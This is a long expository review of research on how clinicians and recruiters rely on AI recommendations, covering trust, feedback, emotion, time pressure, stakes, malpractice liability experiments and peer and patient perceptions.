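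Trust explained little of the dermatologists' behaviour, accounting for 5.8% of the variation in the weight of advice. Küper and colleagues report 24% and 21% for the two reliance rates, but their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The larger figures match the unsquared correlations, so they are probably a reporting error. The dermatologists rated their trust after judging the images, and some may have reported more trust because they had just followed the advice. Enjoyment of technology, confidence in handling it and need for cognition predicted neither trust nor reliance.

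Longer experience did not make the dermatologists more accurate on these images. With the AI, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among those with up to five years in the field, and from 64.1% to 65.2% among the others. The experienced group's greater scepticism therefore had little basis in their results, but they couldn't have known this because nobody told them their results until the end. A dermatologist who believes she is right 90% of the time has good reason to overrule an AI that is right 80% of the time. Dermatologists might also do better in a clinic than they did with photographs, because they could examine the patient and ask how long the mole had been there.

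The study also captured only the beginning of the loop because the dermatologists received no feedback. They brought their general readiness and formed a first impression, but had no results to revise it with. The AI also gave them no reasons. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, physicians who tried a different system often went back to their own assessment when they could no longer follow the system's rationale.

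Doctors say they would behave much as these dermatologists did. According to *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, 18 studies found that between 64% and 86% of physicians and trainees thought a doctor who disagreed with an AI should follow their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. That approach only helps doctors who notice that they disagree, and they are less likely to notice if they see the AI's answer first.

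### When following the AI hides its mistakes

Experience can correct misplaced trust only if people see and use evidence against the system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 105 physicians in one experiment and 118 in another. These 223 doctors, whom the researchers recruited online from many specialties, are different people from the 223 mentioned earlier.

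Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and saw at once whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because both groups responded the same way. In Experiment 1, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In Experiment 2, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing.

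At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates. The last row of the table follows from the share of patients treated.

| | Exp. 1, "high" | Exp. 1, "low" | Exp. 2, "high" | Exp. 2, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
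| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Untreated patients, out of 30 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 19 |

The physicians followed the labels, and in Experiment 1 their choices made the labels look accurate. Because more of the "high" patients got an effective drug, about 65% of them recovered, compared with 48% of the "low" patients. A physician who noticed only which group did better would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, she had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients. But she left only about three "high" patients untreated, too few to show how "high" patients would have done without the drug.

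In Experiment 2, the average physician left about 19 "low" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover. That was ample reason to doubt the drug, yet the average rating for that group was still 47, so scarce evidence can't be the whole explanation. Ratings for "low" patients were near the middle of the scale in both experiments, although the correct answer was 50 in Experiment 1 and 0 in Experiment 2. The accuracy of the 51 in Experiment 1 may therefore be a coincidence. For "high" patients, ratings in both experiments were close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered and paid little attention to the patients they hadn't treated.

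In Experiment 1, the physicians' general opinion of AI did not predict how often they gave the drug, and neither did how reliable they thought this particular AI was. They could therefore act on the AI's classification without reporting much trust in it.

Deferring to the label was reasonable at first, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease, the drug or the patients. The ratings they gave after 60 outcomes are harder to defend. The experiments had no group that received labels from a person, so they don't show that AI makes the problem worse. Members of the public made the same errors in an earlier version that did not attribute the classification to an AI.

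The same thing can happen in a hospital when a recommendation determines who gets a test. If software rates a patient as low risk and the physician therefore orders no scan, the physician has no scan to check the rating against. One remedy is to give clinicians evidence about the system that doesn't depend on whether they followed it. Gaube and colleagues suggest a calibration phase before use, in which clinicians work through cases selected to show the system's strengths and weaknesses. They would see some of its mistakes before any patient was at risk, although the aversion experiments suggest that some clinicians would trust it too little afterwards.

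### An AI that shows its tools

When outcomes arrive late or never, clinicians can still judge a system by the steps it shows them. Some language models can search the medical literature, measure parts of an image or run a clinical calculator while they work on a case, and show the user each step. In the preprint *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with these tools on and off. They also included GPT-4o, an older model that answers without showing its reasoning. Three American physicians judged the output on 315 written cases with images, without being told which system had produced it.

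In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it started with the same drug, but then searched the guidelines, found that adenosine can constrict the airways of people with asthma, and correctly changed its recommendation to verapamil.

The physicians preferred the tool-using version's reasoning in 84% of cases. In the other 16%, they may have preferred the other version or rejected both. They also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, and put the tool-using version first in 49% of cases, the same model without tools in 32% and GPT-4o in 19%. Their most common reason for trusting the tool-using version's reasoning was that it cited literature or guidelines, and their most common reason for distrusting it was that it was circular.

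Yan and colleagues attribute physicians' preference for the tool-using version to transparency, but that version was also right more often. Their figures imply that it got 35% of the cases right, against 22% for the same model without tools. Physicians who recognised better answers would have ranked it higher even without seeing its steps. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show physicians the same answers with and without the steps.

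The physicians ranked the tool-using version first in 49 of the 205 cases it got wrong. Yan and colleagues call this overreliance, which is too strong, because the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even when all were wrong. The finding is still a reason for caution about citations. A physician who opens the guideline and reads the passage on asthma has evidence for the recommendation, while one who is reassured only because there is a guideline trusts the answer for how it looks. Rankings don't show which kind of trust a physician had.

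### What is known about recruiters' trust

Researchers know much less about how recruiters come to trust or distrust a system. The admissions experiment resembles hiring, but its participants were mostly young people in a university laboratory who had no applicants of their own to choose. The freelance recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment overruled 15% of the recommendations from software that was always right. Since it made no mistakes that could have put them off, confidence in their own judgement is a likelier reason. But that experiment measured reliance within a single task, and trust may develop differently over months of use.

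The loop is also likely to work badly in hiring, because recruiters rarely learn how their decisions turned out. A recruiter's trust has to rest mostly on other things, such as the vendor's accuracy figures, the time he saves, and whether the ratings match his own impression of the resumes. That match mainly measures agreement, even though it feels like a test of performance. A recruiter who overvalues applicants from well-known companies will come to trust software that does the same, and will lose confidence in a more accurate system that rates those applicants lower.

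## How emotion, stress and pressure affect the use of advice

A person's trust in a system usually changes over weeks or months, but their emotions can change within an hour. A physician may accept a warning at the start of a shift and dismiss a similar one after an argument, even though their opinion of the software hasn't changed.

Psychologists call an emotion integral if the decision itself causes it, as with the dread of missing a cancer, and incidental if it carries over from something else, such as a quarrel at home. Only an integral emotion can contain information about the case, but people often don't know where a feeling came from.

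### How a feeling can change a decision

People can treat a feeling as information about risk. A physician who feels uneasy about a patient may conclude that the patient is in danger and accept a warning she would otherwise have questioned. Her unease is useful evidence if it comes from seeing that the patient's skin is grey, but if it comes from sleeping badly, it makes the warning seem more credible for no good reason.

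Arousal, or how activated a person is on a scale from calm to agitated, can narrow attention. A radiologist with a racing heart may look at little beyond the region the software has coloured, or may read the recommendation and skip the explanation. Researchers measure arousal separately from valence, which is how pleasant a feeling is, because arousal can come with pleasant or unpleasant emotions.

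Anticipated regret is the regret people expect to feel if a choice turns out to be wrong. Before deciding, they imagine this for each option and lean towards the one they would regret less.

Suppose software warns that a patient on a ward may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician can start antibiotics or override the alarm. Count the harm of unnecessary treatment as 1 and the harm of delaying necessary treatment as 9. If she considers only the patient, she should treat when

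chance that the alarm is right × 9 > chance that it is false × 1

which means whenever the chance that it is right exceeds 10%. If alarms of this kind are right 8% of the time, she should override them.

Anticipated regret can push a clinician to follow a sepsis alarm. If she overrides a correct alarm, the patient gets worse within hours, the record shows that she dismissed the warning, and she can easily imagine having done otherwise. If she follows a false alarm, the patient takes some antibiotics he didn't need and goes home. She may never learn that the alarm was false, because a patient who never had sepsis can look like one cured by the drugs.

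If expected regret adds 10 to the cost of overriding a correct alarm and nothing to the cost of following a false one, the 9 in the formula becomes 19, and the threshold falls from 10% to 5%. She now treats all the patients whose alarms are 8% likely to be right. Out of every 100 such patients, 92 get treatment they didn't need, a total harm of 92. Overriding all 100 alarms would have delayed treatment for eight patients, a total harm of 72.

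Expecting regret can also make people less willing to follow the software's advice. A physician who decides against surgery, then changes her mind because the software recommends it, will remember that her first decision was right if the operation goes badly. A recruiter can expect to regret hiring a bad applicant but not rejecting a good one, so he has a reason to question high ratings and accept low ones. Fear of a lawsuit can have similar effects, but people can also regret a mistake that nobody else knows about.

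### Irritable patients in the emergency department

Clinicians can have strong feelings about a patient without making different decisions, according to an experiment that did not involve AI. In *When emergency physicians meet patients displaying irritable behaviours*, Isbell, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 134 experienced emergency physicians four simulated patients each. The patients were irritable or calm, with or without a history of mental illness. For each patient, the physicians read the health record, watched a video of the encounter and saw the physical examination results. They then assessed the patient, ordered tests, made clinical decisions and gave a diagnosis.

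The physicians reported more anger, anxiety and fatigue, and less empathy and engagement, with irritable patients. They also judged these patients to be less cooperative, worse at describing their medical history and more likely to be exaggerating their pain. Many of these reactions were stronger among physicians who said that uncertainty and possible bad outcomes caused them stress. A history of mental illness did not change the effects.

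The patients' irritability had no detectable effect on what the physicians did. According to the medical news service epocrates, the unaffected outcomes included test ordering, admission, the need for a consultation and diagnostic accuracy. It also reports that about 53% of final diagnoses were correct, so the cases were hard enough for a difference in accuracy to show. But with 268 irritable and 268 calm encounters, the margin of error on that difference is roughly eight percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

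Isbell and colleagues conclude that irritability did not affect the quality of care. This conclusion is safe only for conditions like those in the experiment, where physicians received the record and examination results regardless of what they thought of the patient. On a real ward, a physician who thinks a patient is exaggerating may ask fewer questions and so have less information when deciding.

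Clinicians' own accounts give a different impression. In an earlier study, *Emotionally evocative patients in the emergency department*, Isbell, Tager and Beals (2020) asked emergency nurses and physicians to recall an angry encounter, a positive one and one with a patient who had a mental health condition. They perceived greater risks to patient safety in the angry encounters. They may have been right, or they may have assumed that such strong feelings must have affected their work. The 2026 experiment is better evidence about clinicians' decisions because the researchers observed those decisions.

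Emotion could still affect a later decision through the patient's notes. In a similar experiment, described in Relias Media's *Irritable Patient Behavior Affects Emergency Nursing Assessments*, emergency nurses were more likely to use negative descriptions when documenting irritable patients. A colleague who reads those notes, or software that uses them to produce a recommendation, would start from a less favourable account of the patient.

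### Arousal and advice with explanations

Most of the experiments on emotion and AI advice come from one group of researchers at the German universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld. Their participants usually choose between safer and riskier lotteries, receive a recommendation from a computer system, and then choose again. The task requires no professional knowledge and has no correct answer, because how much risk to take is a matter of preference. Researchers can therefore tell whether participants followed the advice, but not whether following it was the right decision.

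*Human Emotions in AI Explanations* (Thommes, Lammert and colleagues, 2024) compared how much weight participants gave to advice presented in five ways. One version had no explanation, one listed every factor behind the recommendation, and one listed only the three most important factors. Of the other two, which listed no factors, one told participants in an authoritative tone what to do, and the other suggested that emotion might have influenced their first choice. Highly aroused participants gave the advice more weight when it came with the three main factors or the remark about emotion than when it came with no explanation. Calmer participants gave more weight to advice with no explanation than to advice with the three factors. Valence, meaning how positive or negative participants felt, had no consistent effect.

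According to Lammert's (2025) dissertation, *Human Factors in XAI*, the researchers measured participants' arousal and split them into two groups at the median. They did not induce high or low arousal. People who arrive agitated may differ from calm people in other ways, such as their interest in the task, so arousal may not have caused the difference between the groups.

Dividing people at the median can also hide a difference between the middle and the extremes, which a later experiment seems to have found. In Paderborn University's *Between excitement and composure*, 73 participants imagined emotional situations and then worked on a task that was either solvable or impossible, while researchers measured their heart rates. Those with high or low arousal followed the AI's recommendations more often than those in between. Suppose the calmest third and the most agitated third each follow 60%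 of recommendations, and the middle third follows 40%. Each half of a median split contains one outer third and half of the middle third, so both halves follow about 53%.

The researchers suggest that moderately aroused people examine recommendations more critically. That may be true, but people can also reject advice without examining it. The curve is also based on only 73 participants, about 25 in each third.

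In another experiment, published as *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?* (2025), Lammert made all the participants angry, after first instructing some of them to stay neutral and approach the task analytically. Participants followed the advice more when it came with an explanation, and more still when they had also received the instruction. Lammert suggests that such instructions could lead professionals to more objective decisions, but the experiment measured how far people followed the advice, not how objective their decisions were. It also had no calm group, so it can't show what effect anger itself had. Other members of the research group say the instruction reduced the emotion but was too weak to remove its influence on the decision.

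In Schütze, Lammert and colleagues' *Emotional Debiasing Explanations for Decisions in HCI* (2023), the researchers induced either anxiety or happiness in participants before a lottery task. Heart rates rose more in the anxious group. But in the part of the study that measured heart rate, only six participants changed their choice after an explanation, so the emotions seem to have had little chance to affect the use of advice.

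### What people remember and understand

Emotion might affect reliance by changing how much of an explanation people take in. Richter, Schütze and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 students in *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention*. The students first spent five minutes remembering a real event that had made them afraid (15 students) or happy (9). An animated agent then estimated how willing each student was to take risks and explained how ten personal characteristics, such as gender and political views, had affected its estimate. Software that reads facial expressions recorded sudden rises in arousal.

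The incidental emotion from the remembered event had no significant effect on how many characteristics the students could recall. Arousal during the explanation didn't affect recall either, but it was linked to poorer understanding, measured by asking students whether each characteristic had raised or lowered the estimate. With each burst of arousal, the odds of a correct answer were about 36% lower. A student with a 75% chance of answering correctly would drop to about 66%.

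The explanations could upset or excite students. Almost 60% of students showed a burst of arousal when the agent explained the role of their gender, compared with about 20% when it explained the role of their attitude to lifelong learning. Explanations could therefore be hardest to understand when they concern the things people find most personal. But the researchers only observed the arousal, so a confusing explanation could have caused both the arousal and the wrong answer.

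A programming error made the agent give most students a wrong explanation of how their attitude to the future had affected its estimate, which created an accidental test of reliance. Later, 80% of the frightened students gave answers that matched the wrong explanation, compared with 44% (four of nine) of the happy ones. This is only weak evidence that fear makes people accept what a system tells them, because the happy group was small and the overall test for such differences between the groups was not significant. Richter and colleagues also point out that the students' mood may have changed how they judged the effect of an uncertain future, regardless of what the agent told them.

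### Pressure to perform

Unlike lotteries, tasks with right answers can show whether pressure makes people use advice better or worse. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 American crowd workers, all lay people, judged whether each hotel review was genuine or fake, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right half the time. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw highlighted words, and a third saw a written explanation from ChatGPT.

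Every participant worked on eight reviews under each of three payment rules. The basic rule paid $0.50 for each correct answer. Under payment pressure, participants also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer, which raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30. Under time pressure, they earned the $0.50 only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

Under payment pressure, people took 40% longer to give their first answer and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Relative self-reliance, the share of correct first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong, fell by 6% when the advice came with no explanation and by 8% when it came with a written one. It did not fall when the explanation consisted of highlighted words.

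Time pressure did more harm. Participants spent about 20 seconds on each review, although they were allowed 30, which was all they had needed under the basic rule. With either kind of explanation, they kept fewer correct answers when the AI was wrong and accepted fewer of its corrections when it was right. Together, these declines mean that participants became worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith attribute the declines to anxious participants relying on the AI, but greater reliance alone would have led participants to accept more of its corrections.

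The researchers did not measure anxiety, so the participants may have had too little time to think rather than felt anxious. Each person's rates are also imprecise. The AI was wrong about four of the eight reviews under each rule, and people get only about half of such reviews right on their own, which leaves about two answers per person for calculating relative self-reliance.

### Higher stakes

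Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested whether people check advice more carefully when more depends on the decision. In the study, 52 lay people recruited online judged from images whether invented creatures made of blocks had a bone disease, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about 28 of the 40 images. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a bonus of £1.50. The high-stakes group read that it was life-threatening and needed invasive treatment, and that they could earn £4.50 but would start to lose the bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

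With the AI, the high-stakes group took longer over each decision but was no more accurate, and it followed more of the AI's wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the typical participant in the high-stakes group kept 33% of their correct answers, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

Extra time seems to have helped only when the stakes were low. In the low-stakes group, the odds of keeping a correct answer despite wrong advice roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time. Johnson reports that high-stakes participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but the estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference to them (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1).

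It isn't clear how the higher stakes had their effect, or whether participants felt them at all, since the median rating of the task's importance was the maximum of five in both groups. The description of the disease also made both kinds of error more serious, because a missed case could be fatal and a false diagnosis meant invasive treatment. Anticipated regret therefore gives no clear prediction, and Johnson did not measure it. Johnson suggests, as one possible explanation, that the images left people unsure of their judgement, so under pressure they let the AI share the responsibility.

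A much larger set of experiments suggests the opposite. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, using questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In the experiments with stakes, a correct answer earned $0.10, a wrong one cost $0.10, and declining cost nothing, so a guess was worthwhile only if it was more than 50% likely to be right. The table covers two of the five experiments, with 812 and 843 participants. In the second, participants saw a reminder of the stakes before every question.

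| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: declined to answer | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 2: correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 2: requests for advice (of 6) | – | – | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Study 3: declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 3: correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 3: requests for advice (of 6) | – | – | 5.3 | 4.5 |

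With money at stake, people asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers. Stakes also raised accuracy from 7% to 14% in another experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically. But the stakes offset only a small part of the harm from having AI. Participants with AI still declined far fewer questions than those without it, were right much less often, and were far more confident. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, the average confidence rating was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

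These results don't show that stakes make people better judges of advice, because the AI was nearly always wrong and anyone who became more sceptical of everything it said would have done better. Johnson's AI was right 70% of the time, so general scepticism would have led participants to reject many correct answers. The tasks also differed in what people could do instead of following the AI. Someone who has seen the film may remember the uniform, and someone who hasn't can decline, whereas Johnson's participants had to choose between healthy and ill. A clinician in doubt can often order another test or ask a colleague, which is closer to being able to decline, but may not have that option when an alarm requires an immediate response.

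### Anxiety and technostress among professionals

Research on health professionals' feelings about AI consists mostly of surveys and interviews. *Health Care Professionals' Concerns About Medical AI and Psychological Barriers* (Arvai, Katonai and Mesko, 2025) reviewed 32 studies, nine of which dealt mainly with technostress, the strain of having to adopt or use new technology. Health professionals worried about losing their jobs, skills and control over decisions, and about harm to their relationships with patients. Many were still curious about AI and willing to train in it, and Arvai and colleagues describe the general attitude as positive.

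The review can't show how common anxiety is. It drew on articles found by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "fear", "anxiety" and "resistance", so its sample was bound to favour reports of worry. Several of the studies surveyed students rather than qualified staff. The review also ranks attitudes on its own scale from scepticism to fear, although a sceptical physician who wants to see a clinical trial may not be anxious.

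We can't tell from a person's general worry about AI what they will do with a particular recommendation. An anxious physician might avoid the software and miss its corrections, or follow it because disagreeing would make her more anxious. In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists' reported trust barely predicted their behavior, and reported anxiety may not predict it any better.

The evidence therefore doesn't show whether stressed clinicians follow AI more or less than calm ones do. The experiments on pressure and stakes tested AI without patients, and the emergency physician experiment, which measured professional decisions, didn't include AI. Hurried people used advice worse in the hotel experiment, so a hospital would have better reason to remove an unnecessary countdown from its software than to install software that monitors its doctors' heart rates.

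None of these experiments tested recruiters. The programme of the NeuroIS Retreat (2026), a research meeting, includes a proposal, *The Neural Recruiter*, to study how people work with generative AI on high-stakes decisions, but it has no results yet. An employer could start by checking its own records to see whether recruiters overrule the software less often as a hiring deadline approaches. If they do, the employer would still need to find out whether the recruiters were anxious or only short of time, and whether the recommendations they stopped overruling were right.

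## How fear of blame and loss of reputation steers decisions

Anticipated regret can affect a decision even if nobody else learns of the mistake, but blame comes from other people. A physician who overrules software may have to explain her decision to a hospital committee, a patient's lawyer or a jury, and her colleagues may think less of her for consulting the software at all. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to people who can reward or punish the person who made it. It can make people more careful, but it can also make them choose the option that is easiest to defend.

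### When the professional's safest choice is not the best one

A professional who receives a recommendation can follow it or override it, and it can turn out to be right or wrong.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Professional follows it | The patient or employer benefits, and the professional gets little credit | Someone suffers harm, but the professional can point to the software's advice |
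| Professional overrides it | Someone suffers harm, and the professional has dismissed a correct warning | The patient or employer benefits, but often nobody notices |

According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so a lawyer could find a dismissed warning years later.

Suppose a physician must choose between her own dose of a drug and the software's. One of the two is right, and the wrong one does the same harm whichever it is. She thinks the software has a 40% chance of being right, so the patient does best if she overrides it. But suppose that, after a bad outcome, a court would hold her liable 20% of the time if she had followed the software and 50% of the time if she had overridden it. Her risk of liability is then

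following: 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%

overriding: 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%

With these figures, overriding the software is safer for her only if its chance of being right is below about 29%. Between 29% and 50%, her interests conflict with the patient's, because she is safer giving a dose that she believes is probably wrong. The conflict would disappear if courts blamed her equally for wrongly following the software and wrongly overriding it.

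A recruiter deciding whom to put forward is in a similar position. If he recommends the top-ranked applicant and she performs badly, he can tell the hiring manager that the software rated her highly, but if he recommends a low-rated applicant who performs badly, he has only his own judgement to point to. Fear of blame therefore gives him little reason to look for good applicants among those with low ratings.

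### Jurors and a missed brain bleed

In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in an invented malpractice case. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and each participant decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describe the results. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

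| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants blamed the radiologist for missing the bleed significantly more often when the AI had found it than when there was no AI. When the AI had missed it too, they blamed the radiologist slightly less than when there was no AI, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.33). The evidence that an AI system could hurt a radiologist's defence by disagreeing with her is therefore much clearer than the evidence that it could help by agreeing.

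Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes made them more lenient in the bleed case. The reductions in the cancer case were only six or seven points, with about 136 people in each group, so they may be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a reminder of the AI's imperfection makes people more forgiving of human error. That could explain the effect of the false alarms, but an error rate of 1% hardly makes the AI seem unreliable. That figure may instead have made participants more lenient because they could conclude that the bleed was hard to see if such a reliable system also missed it.

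Bernstein and colleagues again used a brain bleed case in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, which Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* and AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describe. In the case, a patient arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating physician needed to rule out a brain bleed before giving a drug that can worsen bleeding. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage.

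Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, saw the flag, and read it again. Nearly 75% of participants (106 of 142) found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% (74 of 140) when the radiologist read it twice. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Penn State describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after a single reading, but the counts give 41%.

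The 53% is close to the 56% who blamed the radiologist in the earlier experiment when there was no AI. Radiologists who first read the scan without the AI may therefore avoid most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI, although the two figures come from separate groups of participants.

The researchers did not test why the extra reading helped. One explanation, reported in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, is that participants saw two readings as careful professional judgement and one as passive deference to the machine. But a radiologist who overruled the machine was hardly deferring to it, so a single reading may just have looked careless. The experiment also cannot show whether participants valued the independent first opinion or only the second look.

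The second reading didn't help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. A hospital that adopts double reading could therefore reduce its legal risk without catching more bleeds. Bernstein and colleagues expect double reading to make radiologists more accurate by limiting anchoring and automation bias. But the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial did no better when they judged cases before seeing the AI's answer.

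Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, argues that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, because it will count against them if they disagree and are wrong. When they agree with it to protect themselves, patients face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

### Jurors and an unusual treatment

Some legal scholars expected liability to discourage physicians from following AI advice. Malpractice law favours standard care, so a physician who accepted advice to do something unusual would seem to take a legal risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 passed the comprehension checks.

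Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and her physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose. She was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the question to a lay jury. Higher ratings in the table mean the physician being judged seemed more reasonable, and so less likely to be liable.

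| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the physician's rating rose by 1.2 points when the AI supported the chosen dose, whether or not that dose was standard. Choosing the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.7 points. A physician who wanted to avoid blame therefore had no reason to reject the AI's advice when it was unusual, and had a strong reason to accept it when it was standard.

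In 2023, American adults rated a physician only 0.4 points higher when the AI supported the decision. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern held. The direction was the same, but the effect was about a third of its earlier size. Public attitudes may have changed, or the difference may come from how participants were recruited and small changes in the wording. The German physicians were more lenient than the lay groups, but they too rated a colleague lowest for giving the high dose against the AI's advice.

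The lowest ratings thus went to a physician who departed from both standard care and the AI's recommendation. For most patients, a hospital should be suspicious of that combination. But some patients need unusual treatment, and a physician who recognises this and overrides the AI will find her decision hard to defend if the outcome is bad. Tobia and colleagues note that a high enough risk of harm to the patient should outweigh the legal incentive to follow the AI.

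### What hypothetical verdicts leave out

Participants in these experiments read a short account alone and did not decide a real case, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and argue with one another before they decide. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, although lawyers consider the likely verdict when they negotiate. The differences between versions of the account are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

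Because every story also began with a harmed patient, the experiments measured only how much people blame a physician after harm has occurred. Her legal risk depends both on that blame and on how often her decisions cause harm, and she may harm more patients if she follows a poor system to avoid blame.

The experiments also measured jurors' opinions, which affect patients only if clinicians expect them and act on them. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. But in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, only two said they trusted the AI when it contradicted their first impression, compared with 33 who trusted it when it agreed with them. This suggests that fear of liability has not made radiologists trust AI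 over their own judgment, though they may still agree with it defensively, for example by ordering another scan to protect themselves after a flag they distrust.

### What colleagues and patients think

Clinicians may also lose standing with colleagues by using AI, even when nothing goes wrong. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals to rate a physician who prescribed a new drug for a patient with diabetes. There were three versions of the case, all with the same patient and prescription. The physician used no AI, used generative AI (software that writes its own answers, such as ChatGPT) as the main aid to the decision, or used it to verify the decision.

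| | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1–7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience (1–5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Using AI as the main aid lowered the physician's skill rating by more than two points out of seven, and using it to verify lowered the rating by about one. Half of the skill score came from ratings of how appropriate the new drug was, so participants seem to have judged the same prescription less appropriate when AI had contributed to it. They still rated the technology slightly above the midpoint, on average, for helping to ensure an accurate assessment, and higher if the hospital had customised it.

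Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who asked for advice seemed less competent to others. Their experiment did not test how a physician was judged for consulting a colleague or a textbook, so it can't show how much of the penalty was specific to AI. The participants volunteered from a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians and answered in August and September 2024. Opinions may have changed since then as more clinicians have started to use AI tools.

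A loss of reputation can harm a specialist's practice, because specialists depend on colleagues for referrals. Concern about reputation is likely to matter most when a physician decides whether to use an optional tool. Liability matters more once the hospital has a record of the AI's recommendation. A physician who worried about both would avoid optional AI, missing the corrections a good system would offer, and follow compulsory AI even when it was wrong. She might also consult AI without telling anyone, in which case the hospital could not find out how it affected her decisions.

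Patients' trust depends on how the physician uses the AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine being patients in four eye consultations. In the first experiment, with 489 participants, average trust in the medical decisions was 5.28 out of 7 when the physician used no AI and 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features in the images. It was 5.00 when the AI also suggested a diagnosis.

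In the second experiment, with 570 participants, trust depended on when the physician saw the AI's output. When the AI suggested a diagnosis, the estimates imply average trust of about 5.4 if the physician judged the images first, and about 4.9 if the physician looked at the images and the AI's output together. This fits the participants' comments, in which many worried that a physician would rely too much on the AI, and some wanted the physician to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion.

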